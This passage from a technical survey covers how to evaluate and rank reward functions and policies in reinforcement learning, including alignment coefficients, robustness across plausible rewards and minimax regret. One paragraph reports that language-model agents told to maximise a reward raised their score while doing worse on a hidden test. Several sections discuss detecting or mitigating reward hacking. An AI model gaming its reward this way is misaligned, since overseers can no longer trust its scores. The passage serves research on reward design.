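The proof assumes trajectories that never end. When a clip stops after 200 steps at γ = 0.99, 13 per cent of the last state's potential remains in the return. This could reverse the ranking of two clips with similar returns, so a designer who compares short clips should remove any shaping from the reward first.

### Helping people choose and tune rewards

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. The task was a small grid world in which an agent tries to avoid hunger but cannot eat while thirsty. Participants saw 12 trajectories in order of quality, then chose which of two reward functions better matched that order. Each participant made this choice with the reward functions alone, with the coefficient added, and with both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings.

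| | Rewards only | With coefficient | With coefficient and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the reward that trained better agents | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Reported workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time | 661 s | 334 s | 393 s |

The improvements in choice and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. The times also exclude the work of ranking the trajectories.

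In 11 of the 12 pairs, participants chose between a usable reward and a useless one. Agents trained on the worse reward avoided hunger for fewer than 2 of 200 steps on average, compared with about 30 to 52 steps for those trained on the better one. The ranking that participants saw came from the task's own metric, which the researchers later used to judge the trained agents. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people find a bad reward when the reference ranking is reliable, but it does not test whether the coefficient helps when the ranking comes from a fallible human expert.

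Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 other practitioners a harder task: setting eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of clips and picked the better one in each, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. After every change to the weights, all participants saw the new returns, and six also saw the coefficient.

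The researchers trained agents on each participant's final reward. On average, the agents landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time for the group with the coefficient and 20 per cent for the other five participants (p = 0.042). Reported workload was about 30 per cent lower with the coefficient, but participants still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

The individual results show how much the score leaves open.

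| Coefficient of the final reward | Participant saw the coefficient | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.64 | No | 99% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.24 | No | 0% |

The coefficient and the landing rate have a correlation of 0.60, but with only 11 rewards the true correlation could be from about zero to almost 0.9. All three rewards with a coefficient below 0.6 failed, while those between 0.6 and 0.7 either failed completely or worked almost perfectly.

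A failed landing does not prove that the reward ranked behaviour badly. The reward that scored 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else, so it may have been hard to learn from, like the simple reward for pressing a button.

### Learning a reward from the score

Tuning weights by hand took so many attempts that Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models to maximise the coefficient directly. The coefficient changes only when a pair switches order, so it gives a training algorithm no direction in between. They replace the +1 or −1 for each pair with the smooth function

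y·tanh(α·[G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)]),

where y is 1 if the person prefers trajectory τ₁ and −1 if the person prefers τ₂. As α grows, the average over all pairs approaches the coefficient. The loss for one pair is 1 minus this function, so it never exceeds 2.

The limit on the tanh loss matters when some judgements are mistaken. If the reward model scores a pair in the opposite order to the human judgement, with a gap of 10 points, the standard Bradley–Terry loss is about 10 and training continues to push the model to fit that judgement. The tanh loss is close to its limit of 2 and barely changes, so the pair has almost no influence on training. This protects the model from wrong labels, but it can also keep the model from learning a correct judgement about a rare and serious fault.

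Muslimani and colleagues prove that wrong labels do not change the best solution if each label is wrong less than half the time and some available reward fits all the correct ones. The proof requires α to grow without limit, but the experiments use α = 1.

In Lunar Lander, agents landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time with the new loss and 50 per cent with the standard one, a difference that could easily be chance. With the simulator's own reward they landed every time. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the two learned rewards led to returns of 1,011 and 991, far below the 2,540 that agents reached with the original reward.

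The difference was clearer in *Gran Turismo 7*, a realistic racing game. The researchers labelled 1,429 pairs of drives by lap time and learned a single weight, the reward for progress along the track. With the new loss, the weight was 7.0 and the best laps averaged 271 seconds, compared with 0.5 and 278 seconds with the standard loss. Lap times are objective, so this experiment does not test how well the method handles inconsistent human judgements. In a second experiment, the researchers used 118 human judgements of driving style to produce distinct aggressive and timid drivers.

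### The Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient

A few pairs of trajectories may all be too easy to expose a flawed reward. If each pair compares a skilled agent with a clumsy one, many flawed rewards will order every pair correctly. Wang, Ou and colleagues address this in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* by building policies of intermediate quality. Their score, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, starts from pairs of trajectories in which a person prefers one to the other.

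A program first learns a starting policy by copying the rejected trajectories. It then uses the preferred trajectories to estimate Q(s,a), the return from taking action a in state s and behaving like the expert afterwards. Each update multiplies each action's probability by exp(Q(s,a)/α) and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. For example, if α = 1 and two equally likely actions have Q values of 2 and 1, the probability of the better action rises to 73 per cent after one update and 88 per cent after two.

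The designer keeps K policies from this sequence, runs them from the same starting states, and ranks them by their average return under the candidate reward. The score is Spearman's correlation between this ranking and the order in which the program built the policies, averaged over the starting states. Without ties, Spearman's correlation is

1 − 6Σd²/[K(K² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. With five policies, swapping two neighbours gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The score is the same whether the reward swaps the two worst policies or the two best, although only the second mistake affects the choice of the best policy.

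Wang and colleagues compared the score with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in DoorKey, a maze with a locked door, and in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They tested the true reward, a shaped version, two versions with a bonus for an unrelated goal, and an uninformative reward.

| Reward | DoorKey, trajectory score | DoorKey, policy score | HalfCheetah, trajectory score | HalfCheetah, policy score |
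|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shaped | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small unrelated bonus | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large unrelated bonus | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Uninformative | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

The policy score distinguishes between rewards that the trajectory score does not. But the trajectory score used only pairs comparing a trained agent with an earlier version of itself, while the policy score also used new runs of the intermediate policies. Much of the policy score's advantage may therefore come from the extra runs rather than the formula. A designer who can run policies in a simulator could also compute the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient with those intermediate runs.

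The uninformative rewards should score about 0 on average if they are unrelated to quality. In DoorKey the reward is constant, so it probably gives a higher total to agents that take longer to reach the goal. The score of −0.93 in HalfCheetah, where the reward is random, may come from a single unlucky draw.

### When the expert is not optimal

The policy score assumes that all the preferred trajectories come from a single policy that is optimal under the true reward. Wang and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, each update improves the policy if the calculations are exact. Their experiments do not test the assumption, because the researchers trained the preferred agents on the true reward until the agents performed well.

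In a hypothetical example where the assumption fails, an owner prefers one delivery robot to another. The preferred robot takes a short cut, which earns 3 points a day, but also throws parcels over gates, which loses 1 point a day. The rejected robot almost never does either. The owner is right to prefer the first robot overall, but its behaviour is not optimal. The method cannot separate the robot's good habit from its bad one, so it may learn to throw parcels before it learns to take the short cut. In the table below, the estimated advantage of throwing is twice that of the short cut.

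| Policy | Takes short cut | Throws parcels | True score | Proxy that ignores throwing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | −0.23 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 23% | 90% | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 50% | 99% | 0.51 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 99% | 100% | 1.97 | 2.97 |

The proxy ranks the policies in the order the program built them, so it scores 1.0. The true reward ranks the first policy third and scores only 0.7. The test would therefore favour the proxy, which ignores damage to parcels.

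Before using the policy score, the designer can show people pairs of neighbouring policies from the sequence and ask which is better. If people often prefer the earlier policy, the sequence is not a reliable standard. Wang and colleagues also warn that the guarantee weakens when there is too little data to estimate Q well, and that a high score is evidence only about behaviour that the trajectories cover.

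### Which behaviours to compare

A small change in the examples can hide a serious fault in a reward. In the driving example, the reward scored 0.67 on a list that included a driver who crashes on one trip in ten. If that driver crashes on one trip in five, the expected return is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, which is below the parked car's 0. The same reward now matches people's judgements on all six pairs and scores 1.00.

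More trajectories make the score more stable. Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 rewards in the grid world on small sets of trajectories and on a set of 1,200. The average Kendall correlation between the small-set and large-set rankings of the rewards was 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. Ignoring ties, 0.83 means that the small set orders about one pair of rewards in twelve differently from the large set. But 25 trajectories form 300 pairs, which is a lot for a person to compare one by one.

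Random samples also tend to miss rare behaviour, such as the chatbot's bluffs. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that look clearly different, for example by taking them from agents partly trained on different rewards.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests a more targeted check for a known fault. The designer takes a trajectory with the unwanted behaviour and changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the fault. For example, a designer who sees a car driving in circles to collect points for progress can compare the return of that drive with the return of one that skips the circles.

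### How serious is a disagreement?

Like ranking accuracy, both coefficients do not measure how much each mistake matters. To account for this, the designer can look separately at the pairs on which people have a strong preference, or ask people about gambles, as in the calculation of indifference points.

A designer can also express the reward in money. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* notes that the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. If a completed trip is worth $10, staying parked is worth nothing, and the reward counts only these amounts, the car must complete at least 1.16 million trips per fatal crash for driving to score as well as staying parked. The designer can't check such a rate by watching a dozen clips and has to obtain it from accident data and an explicit decision about acceptable risk.

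### Judges who disagree

A low score can also result from the judge's errors or inconsistent preferences. If someone has a 10 per cent chance of answering each question wrongly, even a perfect reward will have an expected score of 0.8. If the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward can satisfy all three preferences, and the best possible score without ties is 0.33. Muslimani and colleagues assume that human preferences contain no such cycles.

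Asking a judge some questions again shows how consistent the judge is, and the same formula can measure agreement between two judges. If a reward agrees with a judge as closely as the judge's repeated answers agree with each other, it has little room to improve on those pairs. Repetition won't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time, such as preferring a driver who looks smooth but ignores pedestrians.

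Consistent judges may also want different things. A passenger may prefer a fast trip that a pedestrian finds dangerous. In the Hopper experiment, Muslimani and colleagues trained a separate reward for each of six judges, so they did not have to combine the judges' preferences. A company that deploys one car for everyone has to decide how much weight to give each group. If it pools the answers into a single coefficient, it implicitly weights each group by the number of pairs that group contributes.

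## Testing whether a ranking holds across plausible rewards

When people disagree about how large the penalty for a breakage should be, or don't know, the designer can check whether the policy ranking changes across the plausible penalties. If the ranking stays the same, nobody has to settle on a single penalty. If it changes, the designer can find out where it changes and which question people need to answer to settle the ranking.

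### The smallest error that can reverse a pair

Suppose the proxy ranks π above π′, and each reward may be wrong by up to δ in either direction. The errors do the most damage when they overrate everything π does more often and underrate everything π′ does more often. They then shrink π's lead by δ times the summed absolute difference in visit counts. The two policies can tie once δ reaches

δ* = [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π′)] / Σ|F^π(s,a) − F^π′(s,a)|,

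and any larger δ allows a reversal.

The two delivery robots differ by 2 deliveries and 0.8 breakages a day, so the denominator of δ* is 2.8. With a written breakage penalty of 2.4, A leads by 0.08 and δ* is 0.029. The robots would tie if a delivery were worth 0.971 and the breakage penalty were 2.429. With a written penalty of 1, A leads by 1.2 and δ* is 0.43.

Each policy's visit counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the denominator is at most 2/(1 − γ). It is much smaller when the policies behave alike, so it takes larger errors to reverse the same lead.

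The threshold is calculated as if all the errors favoured the same policy. Suppose two policies differ by 0.01 in their visits to each of 10,000 state-action pairs. Errors of size δ that all push the same way change the lead by 100δ, but independent errors with standard deviation δ typically change it by only about δ. The threshold is therefore very conservative for random errors, but less so for a policy that training selected because the proxy overrates it.

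### Which policy is best at each weight

Suppose the firm also considers robot C, which makes 5 deliveries a day and never breaks anything, so it scores 5 for every value of w. A ties with B at w = 2.5 and with C at w = 5, and B ties with C at w = 15.

| Cost of a breakage, w | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | A, B, C |
| 2.5 to 5 | B, A, C |
| 5 to 15 | B, C, A |
| Above 15 | C, B, A |

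A firm that knows only that a breakage costs between 3 and 12 can confidently choose B, but can't tell which robot comes second.

When several reward weights are uncertain, changing them one at a time can miss a reversal in the ranking. Suppose the designer values a delivery at 1 and a breakage at −2, and thinks either number could be off by 15 per cent. If only the breakage penalty rises, to 2.3, policy A still leads policy B by 0.16. If only the value of a delivery falls, to 0.85, A leads by 0.10. If both changes happen together, B leads by 0.14.

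*Exact sensitivity analysis of Markov reward processes via algebraic geometry* (Chan and Maaz, 2024) cites a review of cost-effectiveness studies in which 86 per cent varied one parameter at a time and only 45 per cent varied several together. Chan and Maaz's method finds every combination of parameters for which one option beats another. When only the rewards are uncertain, the boundary between two rankings is flat. Uncertain transition probabilities make it curved, because they enter the expected return as a ratio of polynomials. The denominator is always positive, so multiplying through by it gives a polynomial inequality. The method then divides the parameter space into cells within which the polynomial keeps the same sign. The usual alternative, a grid of test points, can misplace a curved boundary.

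A designer can often check whether a ranking holds by re-scoring saved runs under other plausible rewards. *GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents that build predictive models from tabular data. The reward weighted predictive performance at 0.55, planning at 0.15 and code quality at 0.30. The researchers re-scored 3,360 runs under other weights, which leaves the agents' behaviour unchanged. Even with the weights for performance and code swapped, agents told to maximise the reward scored higher on it than ordinary agents, by 0.021 or 0.026 depending on the prompt. Their models did worse on a hidden test, by 0.050 or 0.039, so the reversal between reward and test performance did not depend on the original weights.

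Tsymbalov and colleagues also reran agents under 15 sets of reward weights, which is a different test because the agents can respond to the new reward. They found no statistically clear change in quality, but with 120 runs per set, they could have missed a modest one. They do not claim that the ranking of their methods holds under all weights.

### When a different policy becomes the best of all

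With three robots, the designer only has to compare three scores. But a training algorithm can produce policies that nobody has listed, so the designer has to solve for the best policy under each reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a teaching tool, does this for a grid of 25 squares. The agent receives 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for falling into a pit and −0.1 for every other step. Reaching the goal or a pit ends the run. The agent starts eight steps from the goal and four from the nearest pit.

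At γ = 0.95, going to the goal returns

−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) + 0.95⁷ × 10 = 6.38.

If the reward for the pit is p, jumping in returns

−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) + 0.95³ × p = 0.857p − 0.285.

The two are equal at p = 7.774, and above that the best policy is to jump into the pit. The designer's −10 is almost 18 points below this threshold, but forgetting the minus sign would make it +10, and the best policy under that reward loses about 15 points of true return. The threshold also depends on the discount factor. It rises to 9.21 at γ = 0.99 because the later goal is worth more.

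Relying on the behavior of trained agents would have given the wrong threshold. With p = 5, agents ended up in the pit in all ten training runs, although the goal was worth 6.38 and the pit only about 4. This was a failure of exploration rather than of the reward, because the agents kept falling into the nearby pit before they found the goal. With p = 20, they also jumped in every time, but that was the best policy. Jueng could distinguish the two cases only by computing the best policy exactly, which is rarely possible in a large environment.

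### The lowest and highest lead

The designer can also start from what is known about the true reward, instead of varying a written one. The feasible set contains every reward function consistent with that knowledge. It might include only rewards with a breakage penalty between 1 and 10, or only rewards under which one day's work scores higher than another's.

For a given pair of policies, π and π′, the designer finds the smallest and largest lead that π can have over π′ under any reward in the set. The lead is linear in the rewards, so if the constraints are linear too, standard optimisation software can compute both extremes exactly. If both are positive, π is better under every plausible reward, and if both are negative, π′ is. If one is positive and the other negative, the ranking depends on which plausible reward is used.

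With a breakage penalty w between 1 and 10, robot A's lead over B ranges from 1.2 to −6, so either robot could rank higher. Suppose the owner says she would rather have 6 deliveries and no breakage than 10 deliveries and one breakage. This implies that 6 is at least 10 − w, so w is at least 4. A's lead now ranges from −1.2 to −6, so this one answer is enough to rank B above A.

The designer has to score both policies under the same reward each time, because their score ranges can overlap even when one policy scores higher under every reward considered. If w lies between 3 and 10, A scores between 0 and 7, and B between 6 and 7.4. A reaches 7 only at w = 3, where B scores 7.4, and B leads for every w in this range.

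*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) introduces an algorithm for this calculation called Rob-ReL. It accepts comparisons of trajectories, comparisons of policies, and demonstrations by someone whose return is within a stated amount of the best possible. Each comparison puts one linear constraint on the reward. A demonstration requires that no policy beat the demonstrator by more than the stated amount, which adds one linear constraint for every policy. The rewards that satisfy all these constraints form a convex set, so the search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one.

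To find the lowest possible lead, m, Rob-ReL alternates between changing the reward to lower the lead and raising a penalty on each constraint that the current reward violates. A second search finds the highest possible lead, M, in the same way. The algorithm then estimates the lead as the midpoint, (M + m)/2. The true lead is at most (M − m)/2 away from this estimate, and no other estimate has a smaller worst-case error.

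In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, Alice has unknown preferences over a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road. One policy always steers right and another always steers left. Given six demonstrations and comparisons, the first policy's lead over the second could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL estimates the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. The lead under Alice's true preferences is 0.39. The estimate has the right sign, but the feedback does not establish which policy is better, because some rewards that fit all of it put the second policy ahead. Picking an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback, as most methods do, could misjudge the lead by up to 1.64.

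A reward of 0 everywhere fits every kind of feedback that Rob-ReL accepts and scores all policies equally, so the interval always includes 0. The most conclusive result is therefore an interval with 0 at one end, which means that no plausible reward reverses the order. The designer can exclude the zero reward by fixing one weight, such as setting the value of a delivery to 1.

The two extremes also don't show how much of the set lies on each side of zero. Chan and Maaz similarly argue that if a method computes only the highest and lowest total reward, and the value that matters lies between them, a policymaker still doesn't know which parameters lead to which decision.

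### How likely each rank is

If some rewards are more plausible than others, the designer can give each policy a probability of being best. If w is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3, robot A is best for three quarters of the range, so its probability is 0.75. If w is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 20, the probabilities for the three robots are as follows.

| Robot | First | Second | Third |
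|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 13% | 79% |
| B | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| C | 26% | 53% | 21% |

These figures depend on the probability distribution the designer chooses for w. If the logarithm of w is uniform between 0 and ln 3, w still ranges from 1 to 3, but A's probability of being best rises from 0.75 to 0.83.

Bayesian inference updates such probabilities when people express preferences. Suppose w could be 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely, so A has an even chance of beating B. The owner says she prefers 7 deliveries without a breakage to 10 with one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this answer is 12 per cent if w is 1, 27 per cent if 2, 50 per cent if 3 and 73 per cent if 4. Multiplying by the starting probabilities and rescaling lowers the chance that A is better to 24 per cent. Treating her answer as a strict constraint would have ruled out 1 and 2.

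That difference matters when people make mistakes. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) argues that methods based on strict feasible sets assume perfect answers and cannot handle contradictory ones. If another of the owner's answers implied that w is at most 2, no reward would satisfy both answers. The Bayesian method would still give every value of w some probability, but the designer has to specify how reliable the answers are. If the designer assumes the owner makes fewer mistakes, and so doubles the weight of score differences in the Bradley–Terry formula, the same answer leaves A with a 9 per cent chance.

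The calculation is harder when the reward depends on images. Earlier methods had to find the best policy for every reward they considered, which can take hours for a video game. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by using ranked demonstrations. The method trains a neural network to summarise each screen as a short list of numbers, called features, and then freezes the network. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, so the program can total each demonstration's features once and reuse those totals to compute its return under any weights.

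The program then takes a random walk through the possible weights. At each step it proposes a small change, and it is more likely to accept changes that make the recorded preferences more probable. Over time, it visits each set of weights in proportion to that set's probability. Brown and colleagues generated 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop.

Each sampled reward scores all the policies, so it also ranks them. A policy's probability of holding a given rank is the share of samples in which it holds that rank. Brown and colleagues instead use the samples to find a lower bound that a policy's return exceeds with, say, 95 per cent probability. A policy with a high average return but a very low bound does well only if the uncertain reward weights turn out favourably. Brown and colleagues report evidence that this pattern can help detect reward hacking.

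### Choosing when the order is open

A designer who has to choose a policy before the ranking is settled can use one of several rules. The best-average rule picks the policy with the highest return averaged over the plausible rewards. The maximin rule picks the policy with the highest worst-case return across those rewards. A policy's regret under a given reward is the difference between its return and that of the best policy for that reward, and the minimax regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

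These rules can give three different answers. Suppose a breakage costs 1 with 95 per cent probability and 16 otherwise.

| Robot | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 16 | Average score | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | −6.0 | 8.25 | −6.0 | 11.0 |
| B | 7.8 | 4.8 | 7.65 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| C | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.00 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The best-average rule picks A, maximin picks C and minimax regret picks B. Because the expected return is linear in the reward, averaging the return over rewards gives the same result as using the average reward, here w = 1.75. The best-average rule therefore does not depend on how far apart the plausible rewards are. Maximin picks C because C scores 0.2 more than B in the worst case, although it scores 2.8 less in the far more likely one.

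Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer minimax regret for this reason. Maximin scores a policy under its worst-case reward, where every policy may do badly, whereas a policy has regret only when another would have done better. When there are two policies, the sign of Rob-ReL's midpoint shows which choice has the smaller maximum regret. In Alice's case, choosing the first policy could lose up to 0.62 and choosing the second up to 1.02, so a designer who has to choose now should pick the first.

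The designer has to measure all the rewards in the same unit, although the choice of unit doesn't affect any single ranking. Suppose the firm fixes the cost of a breakage at 1 and treats the value of a delivery as uncertain, at 1 or 1/16. The ranking of the robots under each reward stays the same, but A's largest regret falls from 11 to 0.69, and A replaces B as the minimax regret choice.

Other proposals combine these rules. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) balances the average return against the conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. If a firm choosing among the three robots used the worst 5 per cent of cases and gave the average return between 7 and 95 per cent of the weight, it would choose B. In *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters*, Scheftelowitsch, Buchholz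 and colleagues (2018) calculate each policy's worst, average and best performance. They discard any policy that another matches or beats on all three, leaving open the choice among the rest. None of the three robots would be discarded, and in larger problems the number of remaining policies can grow exponentially.

### Finding the choice and the right question

When the feasible set contains many rewards and the designer may choose any policy, Regan and Boutilier find the minimax regret policy by building up a short list of rewards. They find the policy whose largest regret across the list is smallest, then search the whole feasible set for the reward that gives this policy the most regret. If that regret is no larger than the policy's largest regret on the list, they stop. Otherwise they add the reward to the list and repeat. Searching the feasible set exactly is practical only for small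 problems, but a faster approximation had an average error well under 10 per cent.

The opponent's reward also helps determine which question to ask next. Regan and Boutilier ask yes-or-no questions about whether a particular reward is at least some value, and each answer halves that reward's range. They multiply each reward's range by how often the current policy or the opponent's best policy visits its state, and ask about the reward with the largest result. They therefore don't ask about states that neither policy visits, even if the reward's range is wide.

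The test covered 20 random environments with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, fewer than 100 questions were enough to find a policy and prove it optimal. At that point, the ranges of the rewards still added up to 67.8 per cent of their original total. Always asking about the widest range reduced the total to 15.6 per cent but lowered the regret more slowly. How far the ranges have narrowed therefore doesn't show whether the designer has enough information to choose a policy.

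For robots A and B, the useful question is whether the penalty for a breakage should be more than 2.5, because either answer determines which robot ranks higher. The experiments used simulated answers that were always correct. A real owner is most likely to make a mistake when the robots are nearly tied, but choosing the wrong one then loses little reward.

### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

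Sometimes the designer has no list of plausible rewards but partly trusts the proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy over the steps taken by a trusted reference policy. They look for the policy with the highest worst-case return across this set.

The worst case has a simple formula. Rescale the proxy so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and let g be the new policy's average proxy reward. Let D measure how far the new policy departs from the reference. For each step, take the ratio of how often the two policies take it, subtract 1 and square the result, and D is the average over the reference policy's steps. The new policy's advantage over the reference under the true reward, in standard deviations, is then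 at least

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²).

As before, the correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two rewards. The change in behaviour has a part of length g along the proxy and a part of length √(D − g²) perpendicular to it. In the worst case, the true reward points away from the perpendicular part.

If the limit is positive, every reward in the set ranks the new policy above the reference. A policy with g = 0.5 and D = 0.5 passes this test when r is above 0.71. A policy with a better proxy score, g = 0.6, but D = 2 passes only when r is above 0.905, because more of its change in behaviour is unrelated to the proxy.

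Liu and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, which maximises the proxy score minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. In five environments, including the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations that Pan and colleagues used, policies trained with the new method had better worst-case returns and remained competitive on the true reward. Better worst-case returns are expected, because the new method optimises the worst case. The earlier method's worst-case results also improved when the departure from the reference policy was estimated more accurately, so the new method's formula does not account for its whole advantage.

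The true reward for steps that the reference policy never takes could be arbitrarily bad whatever the correlation, so the guarantee covers only policies that avoid those steps. The value of r is also hard to choose. The researchers tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin, but it doesn't measure how closely the proxy follows the true reward.

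### Adding sampling error

The visit counts so far were exact, but in practice the designer estimates them from a limited number of runs. Suppose the firm tests robots A and B for 100 days each. If breakages occur independently, the estimated difference of 0.8 breakages a day has a standard error of 0.11. Two standard errors either way give a range of 0.58 to 1.02, so the cost at which the robots tie could be from 1.96 to 3.44.

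This can leave the ranking uncertain even when B leads under every plausible reward. If a breakage costs at least 3, B leads by at least 0.4, but at w = 3 two standard errors of the lead are 0.66 after 100 days of testing. The firm would need about 270 days to reduce them to 0.4. If a breakage costs at least 4, B leads by at least 1.2 and two standard errors at w = 4 are 0.88, so 100 days are enough.

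The firm can also compare the two sources of uncertainty to decide what to do next. With w uniform between 1 and 3, uncertainty about the cost gives A's lead a standard deviation of 0.46, and sampling error over 100 days adds another 0.23. Variances add, so the total is √(0.46² + 0.23²), or about 0.52. Testing for 400 days would lower the total only to 0.48, so the firm would gain much more by asking the owner about breakages.

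Lazzati and Metelli prove a similar result for Rob-ReL. With enough runs, the error of its estimate is very likely to be at most (M − m)/2 + ε, where ε is the part due to sampling and to stopping the search early. Halving ε takes about four times as many runs. Rob-ReL also needs more runs when the feedback is nearly contradictory, so that no reward satisfies all of it by a clear margin. More runs would not reduce the worst-case error of 0.82 in Alice's example, because the simulation used exact visit counts and so had no sampling error.

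### A practical procedure

A firm that has to rank a few finished policies can combine these methods as follows.

1. Decide whether the choice needs the better of two policies, the best of several or the full order. Often a pair that would change places further down the list doesn't matter.
2. Run every policy under the same conditions and record how often each relevant event happens. Include events that the present reward ignores. As with the intensive-care thresholds, the firm can then score the same runs under any weights.
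3. Fix one weight as the unit and write down a plausible range for each of the others. Add comparisons that people are sure of, and treat doubtful ones as evidence with a chance of error.
4. For each pair that matters, calculate the lowest and highest lead, changing all the weights together. Then allow for sampling error.
5. If the order is still open, find the weights at which it changes. Ask people about those weights, or run more tests if sampling error is the larger problem.
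6. If the firm has to choose anyway, report how likely each policy is to be best and how much each could lose, and say which rule decided the choice.

If the firm later trains a new policy, it has to repeat the test, because the new policy may do things that none of the old ones did.

The main weakness of the procedure is that the plausible rewards may not include the true one. Suppose the firm is sure that a breakage costs between 4 and 10 points, which puts robot B ahead by 1.2 to 6 points a day. But B also drives across customers' lawns three times a day, which A never does, and nobody has recorded this. If each crossing costs 0.5 points, B loses 1.5 points a day, and at a breakage cost of 4, A is ahead by 0.3. More days of testing and more questions about breakages would make the firm more confident in the wrong ranking.

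The more elaborate methods have the same weakness. The guarantees for Rob-ReL and for correlated proxies both assume that the true reward is in the set. In the Bayesian method, all 100,000 samples use the same features, so they can all omit the same relevant feature. Liu and colleagues tested a version of their method that assumes the true reward depends only on known features. Its advantage shrank when they evaluated it with features absent from training.

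Consistent answers don't prove that the set of rewards is wide enough, though contradictory ones can show that it is too narrow. The firm can ask people who have not seen the reward to watch the runs and list anything they dislike. It can also calculate how large a penalty an omitted event would need to change the order. If the leading policy scores 1.2 more a day but crosses the lawn three more times a day, a penalty of 0.4 per crossing would erase its lead. The owner can judge whether a crossing is that bad without knowing any of the other weights. Adding considerations and widening the ranges makes the set more likely to include the true reward, but leaves more pairs of policies without a settled order.
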